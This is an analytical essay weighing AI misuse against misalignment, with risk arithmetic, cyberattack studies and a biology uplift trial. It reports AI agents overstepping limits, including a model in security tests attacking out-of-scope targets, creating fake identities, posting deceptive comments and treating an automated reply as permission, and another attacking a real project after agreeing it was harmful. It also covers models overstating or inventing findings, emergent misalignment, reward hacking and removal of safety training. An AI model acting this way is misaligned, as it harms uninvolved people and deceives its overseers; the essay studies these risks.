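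On this point thezvi largely agrees with him. He sums up the objection as "People Don't Do Things", and says the few who do try are usually bad at it. But the damage from such attacks follows a power law, so a few events cause most of the harm. Years without a serious attack would then be weak evidence of how bad the first successful one would be.

In the invented example above, would-be attackers might lose patience and give up before starting 99 in 100 of the 30 attempts a year. There would then be about one attempt every three years, and the chance of a success within five years would fall from 95% to about 3%. Nobody knows whether the real share of attempts abandoned this way is closer to 99 in 100 or one in two. Both writers could be right that the protection is unreliable and still be wrong about the size of the risk by a factor of ten or more.

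Attackers' limited patience also makes safeguards more useful. The blogger thinks a determined user can get around any classifier but that attackers mostly won't, so making misuse hard and annoying enough works for now. Agents would weaken this protection. Someone who would never spend six months following instructions might leave an agent running that long, at least for the parts of the work that need only a computer.

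### What still limits an attacker

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would remove most of the limits that skill, numbers and attention place on human attackers, because it would have expert ability, run as many copies and work independently for weeks. The dispute about these three limits is therefore mainly about when such systems will exist and who will have access to them.

Attackers would still be physically limited, since they have to obtain and handle materials. This limit depends partly on law. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no US federal rule required such companies to screen orders.

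Defence can also limit harm. Amodei wants work on early detection, air purification and rapid vaccines, but he expects only modest results, because a contagious agent spreads by itself while a response requires organising large numbers of people quickly. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, which are much less likely to kill and which defenders might keep up with if they invest enough. But better vaccines and secure software would reduce harm from misaligned AI as well as from misuse, so they do not support the claim that misuse in particular has a cap.

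Misuse by definition requires a person who intends harm, so motive is the only limit that is certain to last. A shortage of people who want to kill millions makes such attacks rarer but does not cap the size of each attack. If AI removes the other limits, the harm one willing attacker can do will keep rising as AI improves, contrary to the claim that misuse is bounded.

This still does not show that misuse and misalignment are equally dangerous. A lone attacker would be using rented or downloaded systems, while governments and companies would have better ones and far more copies. The harm the attacker could do would increase, perhaps to the level of a pandemic, but they would be unlikely to take power. The blogger argues that anyone who controls an AI capable of taking over can take over too. That argument applies to the few governments and companies that might control such an AI, and their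 misuse could do as much harm as a misaligned AI. Motive is also a weaker safeguard against them, because far more people want power than want to kill millions.

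## How much one remaining human step limits the harm

An attacker with very good AI might still have to approve a decision, handle a material or collect the money. How far such a remainder holds the harm down is partly a matter of arithmetic. Risk analysts often multiply four quantities:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times A \times p \times D$$

$N$ is the number of actors, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a success. A lack of skill lowers $p$, and also $N$ if it keeps people from trying. A lack of attention lowers $A$. Poor physical reach can lower any of the four.

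### Filling in the formula for hacking

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. For each, they estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the baseline. They then estimated how the four quantities would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of hacking-competition puzzles and one of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They assumed attackers could get past any safeguards.

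No data link a benchmark score to crime, so the researchers relied on judgement. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered one scenario, in which gangs of about ten people use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against small and medium-sized firms. Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence, discussed the estimates with the others online and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. A simulation then repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them.

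In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm, and an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised it much more. No single quantity drove the increases, and the number of attempts was never the main cause. The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI would reduce the harm.

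In the one scenario that both groups covered, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they left out defenders' responses. The human experts' reasons are more useful here than their totals because the reasons show which steps the experts thought AI could not help with.

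### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job used to take people a time $T$. They still do a share $h$ of it at their old pace, and AI does the rest $s$ times as fast. The job now takes

$$T_{\text{new}} = hT + \frac{(1-h)T}{s}$$

and the speed-up is

$$\frac{T}{T_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}} < \frac{1}{h}$$

However fast the AI becomes, the second term cannot fall below zero, so the speed-up never exceeds $1/h$. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors.

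| Human share of the original work | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people keep half the work, it hardly matters whether the AI is ten or a hundred times as fast as they are. If they keep only 1%, the faster AI speeds up the whole attack more than five times as much as the slower one. The maximum speedup also doubles each time the human share halves, so automating more of an attack that is already almost fully automated can still make it much faster.

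Amdahl's law assumes that people and AI take turns, and that the human part takes as long as before. Better AI may shorten that part too, for instance by preparing a summary so that a person can decide in two minutes instead of an hour. The law shows that a human part of fixed length caps the speed of an attack. The claim that misuse will remain bounded also requires the human part to stay that long, and the law gives no reason to expect this.

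Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort in an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models. If "effort" means the work that people would once have done themselves, the remaining human work limits the speed-up to five to ten times. Anthropic does not explain how it measured effort.

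### How many tasks one person can supervise

Anthropic also published times for two tasks in that campaign, which allow a separate estimate of the limit on attention. Let the AI work alone for $a$ minutes and then wait while its operator reviews the result for $r$ minutes. One cycle lasts $a + r$ minutes, and the operator is busy for only $r$ of them, so one person can keep

$$\frac{a + r}{r}$$

tasks going at once. For the task of finding and exploiting a weakness, the midpoints are 150 minutes of AI work and 6 minutes of review, which gives $156/6 = 26$ tasks.

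| Task | AI working alone | Human review | Tasks per operator at the midpoints | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 26 | 7 and 121 |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 20 | 7 and 73 |

The range is wide because a small change in review time affects the result more than a large change in the AI's working time. The calculation also assumes that reviews are evenly spaced and that the operator does nothing else.

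It probably also overstates how much one operator can supervise. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. If, for illustration, checking added half an hour to each task, one person could supervise about five tasks instead of 26. An AI that made fewer mistakes would need less checking, so one person could supervise more tasks even if the AI worked no faster.

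A speed-up of at most ten is consistent with a team of 26 tasks because they measure different things. The speed-up is how much sooner a single operation finishes, and it depends on the human share of the original work. The number of tasks a person can run side by side depends on the human share of the time that now elapses. That share is 6 minutes out of 156, or about 4%, so one person can run $156/6 = 26$ tasks.

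The 10 to 20% cannot be used as the review's share of the original work. If the six minutes of review were 10% of that work, a person would once have done the whole task in an hour, and the AI would have taken 150 minutes to do a part that took people 54. That hardly fits an operation in which, by Anthropic's account, Claude made requests faster than any person could. The 10 to 20% more likely includes human work outside the two tasks, such as choosing targets and starting the campaign.

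### Attempts per year

If people's time is what runs short, the number of attempts follows from a division:

$$A = \frac{\text{hours available}}{\text{human hours per attempt}}$$

One person working full time has about 2,000 hours a year, enough for 20 attempts that take 100 hours each or 20,000 that take six minutes each. Any human time required per attempt limits the number of attempts, but halving that time doubles the limit.

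Murray and colleagues estimated a baseline of about 150 attempts a year for a ten-person ransomware gang. They assumed that half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and the last quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days, which they rounded up to five. With six members working on attacks, the gang could make six attempts a week. The researchers halved that figure because ten people could hardly manage so many operations and would often be waiting for one another.

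They called this a ceiling on the gang's capacity, yet their best estimate for the year was 200. Two other methods had given higher numbers, 350 based on the record of past successes and 400 based on the income a gang would need to stay motivated. So experts can disagree by a factor of nearly three about how often gangs attack, even before accounting for AI.

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by making more attempts. If only one in a thousand of the 20,000 six-minute attempts succeeded, there would be 20 successes a year, compared with 10 from 20 careful attempts that worked half the time. But each attempt also risks arrest. If that risk were 1%, an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average before being arrested, which would take ten hours at six minutes each. For this reason, some of the human experts doubted that gangs would attack much more often even if they could.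 A faster AI does not raise this limit, because it is set by the risk of arrest rather than the attacker's working hours.

### A chain of steps

An attack usually fails if any necessary step fails. Its chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps, each taken on the condition that the steps before it have worked. Five steps at 50% each give

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

If AI raises three of them to 90% and can't help with the other two, the total becomes

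$$0.9^3 \times 0.5^2 \approx 18\%$$

That is almost six times the original chance. Even if the three assisted steps were certain to succeed, the two unaided steps would limit the total chance to 25%. An experiment on only the assisted steps would show a large gain but not this limit.

The ceiling assumes that the attacker tries each step only once. If an attacker can repeat a failed step, three independent tries turn a 50% chance into 87.5%, and two such steps then limit the overall chance of success to about 77%. Retrying is easy for a computer program that has gone unnoticed, but much harder when a failure uses up a rare material or alerts the victim.

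The ransomware study estimates the chances of success for a chain of this kind. After preparation, which the study assumes will succeed, a gang must get through nine technical steps. The most likely baseline chances of success at each step range from 50% to 90%, and their product is about 6%. The victim then has to pay, which happens about 30% of the time, so roughly 2% of attempts end in a ransom. The study's simulation uses ranges instead of single values, so its averages differ from these simple products. With ten such gangs each making 200 attempts a year, these percentages imply about 130 technically successful attacks and fewer than 40 payments.

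If AI made all nine technical steps certain, the share of attempts that end in payment would rise about 16-fold, to at most 30%. The simulated experts thought AI could do little about the payment step, because payment depends on a firm's finances, backups and insurance. Some human experts thought AI might find more damaging data or write better threats, while others pointed to company policy and professional negotiators. $D$ was also limited, because a firm with revenue of 10 to 50 million dollars can pay only so much, and a larger demand might shut it down.

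Defences also limit what an attacker can do at some steps in the chain. According to the simulated experts, better advice does not help an intruder get past a properly separated part of a network, and victims can restore locked files from offline copies. The human experts were less sure that this would protect small firms, because many have poor defences. Where such defences work, they would stop a misaligned AI as well as a criminal.

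Other obstacles are specific to human attackers. Ransomware gangs often rent their software from a criminal supplier and have to win its trust. LockBit, the most active ransomware group of 2022, asked would-be partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. In the experts' discussion, some argued that the hardest barrier to entry is therefore not technical. Others replied that newcomers could use old, published ransomware without a supplier. An unknown gang may still struggle to make its threats believable, though. A better model does not directly give someone a criminal reputation, although it might help them build one.

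### Copies in place of actors

For a misaligned AI, $N$ becomes the number of copies that pursue the unwanted aim, and $A$ depends on computing time instead of working hours. The product must also include the chance that such a system comes to exist. If no step needs a person, $h$ is zero and Amdahl's law sets no ceiling. Only computing power and the target's defences then limit the harm.

Arresting one ransomware gang leaves the others at work, but a developer who notices one copy's failed attempt can shut down all the copies. If 1,000 copies each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, the formula gives an expected ten successes. But if the copies try one after another and the first failure always leads to a shutdown, the chance of even one success is only 1%. The number of copies matters most when failures go unnoticed or when the copies act at the same time.

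*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects more generally that multiplying the same risk factors in every case hides differences in how harm can come about. The four-part formula suits repeated crimes with a monetary cost. It fits badly if people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they cannot take them back, because there are no separate attempts to count.

An attacker who approves each stage of an attack spends time on it but seldom refuses, whereas an employee who reviews a misaligned AI's actions may prevent harm by rejecting them. The employee's attention is also limited, though. Someone who oversees 26 agents and spends six minutes on each result may miss a problem that a longer review would have caught.

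Suppose each attempt at an attack needs ten hours of manual work that no AI system can do. A lone attacker who works 2,000 hours a year can make at most 200 attempts. A misaligned AI with five people working for it full time can make at most 1,000, whether it runs as ten copies or ten million. The attacker could match that by recruiting four full-time helpers. If robots could do the manual work, this limit would disappear for both, and any remaining difference would come from computing power.

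The gap between the two risks grows without limit only if the attacker still needs the ten hours and the misaligned AI does not. That could happen if the hours are spent on supervision rather than manual work. An attacker may have to keep checking that an agent is still doing what the attacker wants, but an AI pursuing its own aim does not need anyone to check it.

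## Whether fully autonomous misuse needs an AI that shares the attacker's aim

An attacker who stops checking an agent's work saves time but has to trust the agent. In a fully autonomous attack, the AI picks the targets, handles setbacks and decides when to stop. It also has to keep to the attacker's purpose, because nobody is there to correct it.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who expects fully autonomous misuse. If the AI reliably pursues the attacker's aim over a whole operation, the attacker has solved a form of alignment, a problem that AI companies are still struggling with. If the AI is unreliable, it may end up following aims of its own, and any harm it causes that way is a case of misalignment. If the dilemma holds, human attention still limits misuse, because attackers can leave an agent unsupervised only to the extent that somebody has solved alignment.

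The dilemma depends on two doubtful assumptions: that the AI must share the attacker's aim, and that an unreliable agent is useless to an attacker.

### Obedience without a shared aim

In a bank robbery, one partner may want the money as much as the ringleader does, while a hired driver just follows instructions and a locksmith believes he is opening the safe for its owner. All three do their jobs, but only the partner shares the aim. If the bank moves the money, the partner will change the plan, the driver will ask what to do, and the locksmith will go home. Many of the ordinary members who staffed Aum Shinrikyo's production sites were probably, like the locksmith, deceived about the purpose of their work.

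An AI system can help an attacker by sharing the attacker's aim, by obeying instructions, or by doing harmless-looking parts of a job without knowing the whole. Obeying already counts as alignment under a common definition. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. AI companies work hard to produce this kind of alignment because customers pay for it, so an attacker only has to overcome the part of the training that makes the system refuse harmful requests.

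Keeping an AI ignorant of the attack's purpose helps an attacker less. Someone has to divide the job into innocent-looking parts and combine the results. If a person does this, the operation is not fully autonomous. If another AI does it, that AI sees the whole plan and might refuse to go along. The attacker could deceive that AI too, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign deceived Claude about the purpose of its work. But an AI that carries out the whole operation discovers more than one that does a single task, so it is more likely to find something that contradicts the false story.

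### Where a compliant system could come from

An attacker needs little more than an account to deceive a company's model about the purpose of a task. The company can still monitor the account and close it, and Greenblatt's scheme relied on that protection.

An attacker can avoid the company by altering an open-weight model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider publishing a model's weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because it gives everyone the fullest access and lets them undo the safety training. These models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. So an attacker who waits half a year can have roughly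 the hacking ability of today's best closed models.

Training a model from scratch would give an attacker more control, but few can afford it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put the cost of training leading models at $100 million as of 2024. Stealing a company's model parameters would put the thief in nearly the same position as the designers without that expense.

The designers have the most control, since they can retrain a system at any time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario and say that a government or a dictator could coerce the designers. Companies currently train their models to refuse some requests even from their own staff, but this depends on the goodwill of the people who train them.

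### Whether obedience lasts

Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance, at each stage of an operation, of departing from what the attacker wants. If the stages are independent, the chance that it stays on course for 100 stages is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

With a 0.1% chance at each stage, the result is about 90%. An agent must therefore be far more reliable to be left alone for a long operation than for a short one.

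How much this matters depends on the attacker's plan. A thief who runs hundreds of agents can lose most of them and still make money. Someone who wants to seize a government with an army of drones gets one attempt, and needs the drones to stay loyal throughout. The dilemma therefore constrains a coup much more than theft.

Attackers may also change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match a person's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the person's goals change. They argue that dynamic alignment allows more misuse, and more sophisticated misuse. A system that held an attacker's original aim too firmly might keep pursuing it after the attacker wanted to stop or do something else. For many purposes, an obedient system would serve the attacker better than one that shared the attacker's aim.

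AISI has tested whether current models can keep pursuing a harmful objective for a long time with nobody directing them. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the models only the objective of taking administrative control of part of a simulated company's network. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

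AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the objective was narrow, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, though a real attacker would benefit from the same kind of mistake. The test shows that a model can work toward an assigned goal for more than a day without a person to keep it on track. It doesn't show that the model would do so for an openly criminal goal with its safeguards on, or against active defenders.

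### Agents that break the rules of their task

In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did far more than it was asked to in a test of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI ran the test in a simulation and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Astra carried an attack on software outside the scope of the test through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. During these runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

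AISI then changed the instructions so that they explicitly limited the model to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

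Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. AISI says only that it is possible the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round, and OpenAI says Astra is generally less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. Socket, a software security company, quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The figures are 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Both sets of results could be correct, because a company can train away a failure that it knows how to test for while a related one persists elsewhere. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures does not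 establish reliability across settings. An attacker who saw an agent behave well in a few trials would face the same uncertainty.

Telling a model more about its target may not prevent an attack either. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test, AISI and Anthropic replayed the episode from the record. AISI edited the model's summary of its work so far to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall, and that the model agreed an attack would be harmful before going ahead. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

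In these tests, the agents pursued the goal people had set but ignored restrictions on how to reach it. There was no sign that they had taken up an unrelated aim. Ignoring restrictions would be a minor fault or even an advantage for many attackers, who want results and care little about rules. But it would hurt an attacker whose plan depended on restraint, such as one who ordered an agent to stay unnoticed or leave the police alone. If a thief's agent attacked a hospital against the thief's orders, the same operation would involve both misuse (the theft) and misalignment (the attack on the hospital).

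Astra's requests for permission also matter for the limit that human attention puts on misuse. An agent that stops to ask needs somebody to answer, which slows its operator down. In some of AISI's runs, an automated reply was enough, so Astra still asked for approval but nobody had to spend time answering.

### Training a model to do harm

An attacker who retrains a model for harmful work may change more than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. About 20% of the retrained model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were misaligned. For instance, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this spread from narrow training to general behaviour emergent misalignment.

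In a control experiment, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become generally hostile, although the code was the same, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more than its content. Another model, trained to accept harmful requests, was more willing to help with harm than the original insecure-code model but showed much less general hostility.

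An attacker who trained malice into a model could thus get a system that is hostile to everyone, including its owner, which supports the dilemma. But a model that only complies with harmful requests seems to carry less of this risk, and compliance is what most attackers need. The evidence for both points is limited because it consists mostly of models' answers to questions, not how they behave over days of work.

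Later work has studied reward hacking, in which a system learns to score highly in training without doing what the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, describes recent evidence that this behavior is "highly generalizable". An agent that had learned to cheat its trainers might also cheat a criminal operator, for example by claiming that a failed theft had succeeded. The overstated findings that Claude's operators had to check in the espionage campaign may be an example, though ordinary error could explain them equally well.

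### Why better alignment can increase misuse

If unreliable agents hold attackers back, more reliable ones should help them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal, and an aligned AGI might let whoever controls it do the same. They argue that without any alignment, catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, perhaps often practically impossible, because operators could not get the system to carry out a plan.

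They then ask which alignment techniques add most to the danger. Much depends on what a technique does and who can use it.

- Learning from feedback is the main method companies use. People, or another AI, rate a model's answers, and training moves the model toward the answers with better ratings. The usual aim is to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to an attacker. Harmlessness works against this, but users often find ways around it, and a little further training can remove it.
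- Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same technique can push the model the other way. It requires access to the model's internals, so for closed models only the designers can use it.
- Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no comparably direct path from this to catastrophic misuse, because it does not aim to change what the model wants. They note one drawback: nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system whose goals were bad from the start.

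Corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system from outside, is a common goal in AI safety. It also means that whoever gains control of the system can repurpose it.

An AI's degree of agency can affect misuse risk and misalignment risk in opposite ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a superhuman agent with the settled goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, whereas a less agentic AGI could not resist and would be easier to misuse. For less capable systems, they expect agency to make misuse worse, since an agent can act on a dangerous objective by itself. The systems that AISI tested in 2026 look more like these less capable systems.

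Even so, they deny that the trade-off is necessary. One argument for necessity is that an aligned AGI, by definition, does whatever its operators want, including harming others. They reply that this depends on whose goals the system follows. If it is aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, there are no outsiders for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough for anyone to direct it through a long harmful plan. But partial alignment could also leave the risk of takeover almost as high as before and still allow single acts of catastrophic misuse.

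A system could be misaligned but fairly safe if its goals had natural limits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast "have fun tonight" with "maximize pleasure", because only the second goal gives a system a reason to keep gathering resources. Some measures should reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, such as slowing the race between companies or requiring outside risk assessments before release.

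They call the matter necessarily speculative and reason about techniques without measuring how much each one increases misuse. AISI's 2026 tests closely fit their worry about partial alignment. Astra was dependable enough to finish a long intrusion, but in a different test it repeatedly went beyond the limits of its task.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also support part of the argument that human limits constrain misuse more than misalignment. They write that misuse depends on people's motives, their access to the AI, their other resources and how closely others watch them. In their view, society would have little influence over a sufficiently powerful AI that was already set on disempowering humanity, but social conditions would matter a great deal in a gradual loss of control.

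### Misaligned coalitions

If one operation can contain both misuse and misalignment, sorting harms into the two categories may seem pointless. Richard Ngo proposes giving up the distinction in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI and offered as a provocation. He says that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself, and that from then on the process would look much the same as if the AI had started it.

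Ngo prefers the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. The humans may be in charge, or the AIs, or nobody may know who is, and he thinks defenders mostly don't need to find out. For instance, detecting an AI that is hiding its real aims is technically similar to detecting one that somebody has given a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, because in both cases certain inputs cause a sudden change in what the system does.

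Ngo finds the size of the coalition more informative than who leads it. People usually treat biological weapons as a terrorist danger and conclude that companies should not publish their models. Ngo points out that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. He argues that a state would have the AI anyway, so open models might mainly help the defence. A misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas differs just as much from one that a major military has deployed widely.

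His proposal suits cases like Greenblatt's escaped AI with its cult, where it would be hard to say which was using the other. It suits other harms badly, because the definition excludes people who aren't trying to grab power, such as a fraudster who wants money or a loner who wants to kill strangers. It is also hard to call a power grab illegitimate when a government carries it out under laws it wrote itself.

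Ngo wants to set aside how an attack begins, but several defences work at the point when somebody gives the order. A model can refuse, a company can close an account, and the police can look for a suspect. When an AI starts by itself, nobody gives an order, so defenders have to catch what it does afterwards.

Who is in charge also affects what happens after an attack fails. Arresting the leader of a human-led coalition may end it if the AI merely obeys, but not if the AI shares the leader's aim and can carry on alone. If the AI is in charge, arresting its human helpers may achieve little, because it can look for others. Shutting down every copy of the AI would stop it, but would not stop a human leader who could download another model.

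## Controlled tests of whether AI replaces an attacker's skill

How much another model would help that leader depends on how much of the missing skill it can supply. Researchers have tested this most directly in biology and hacking, with different results. In the laboratory, beginners with AI completed a demanding series of tasks about as rarely as beginners with only the internet. In hacking, AI systems now carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks without a skilled person.

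### Knowledge that instructions do not convey

Part of an attacker's skill is what researchers call tacit knowledge, the practical ability that people gain only by doing. A protocol can tell a beginner to keep cells alive in a dish, but an experienced biologist can see when the cells are starting to fail. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, attributes much of their failure to a lack of this knowledge, an explanation that fits Aum Shinrikyo's biologists.

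Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. Scientists also have to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time, which a textbook alone can't teach them.

Written questions can test some of this troubleshooting skill. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 difficult ones. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to the same article, while the latest models score 55 to 61% on their own. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

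Beginners who took the test with AI help scored 28%, which is better than the experts' average but about half of what the latest models score alone. The beginners seem to have had somewhat older models, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that beginners can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

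The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. People in the AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the models' safety classifiers were off. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no teacher and no protocols. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

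The five tasks modelled parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks, which the researchers called the core sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

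AI did help with some of the work. In the AI group, 69% of participants kept cells alive, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

AI helped much less with assembling DNA, which requires exact sequences and the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Joe Torres, a senior author of the study, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became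 more convinced that it would have helped.

More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Some tacit knowledge can apparently be learned from videos and a few weeks of practice. The trial therefore supports a weaker version of the skill limit, in which people pick up some practical skills easily but almost everyone fails at others.

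### What nine successes can tell us

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had done so, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Hong and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's. Since the internet group's rate was 6.6%, the data are compatible with a rate of about 1.6% to 17% for AI users. The trial found no significant difference, but it could not distinguish an assistant that gave no help from one that doubled a beginner's chances of success.

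The low base rate caused this problem. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and at those rates 150 people would have been enough. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. An analysis chosen after a trial deserves less trust than one chosen in advance, though several alternative models gave similar pooled estimates.

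The interval's upper end is probably its most useful part. A fivefold gain per task would have been hard to miss, so mid-2025 models probably did not help beginners that much. The lower end allows for the possibility that AI made people perform worse, for instance by leading them to pursue wrong answers. The 1.42 estimate applies to a single task and does not directly measure the effect on a complete weapon project, which would include steps that the trial left out.

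Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but fewer people in each group did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Presumably they expected other limits, such as motive and materials, to keep much of the extra skill from turning into harm.

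### Tests at a desk

The measured gains are larger when the work stays on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of biology tasks in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that combine biology with programming, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. The agents could score well without anyone understanding their answers or acting on them.

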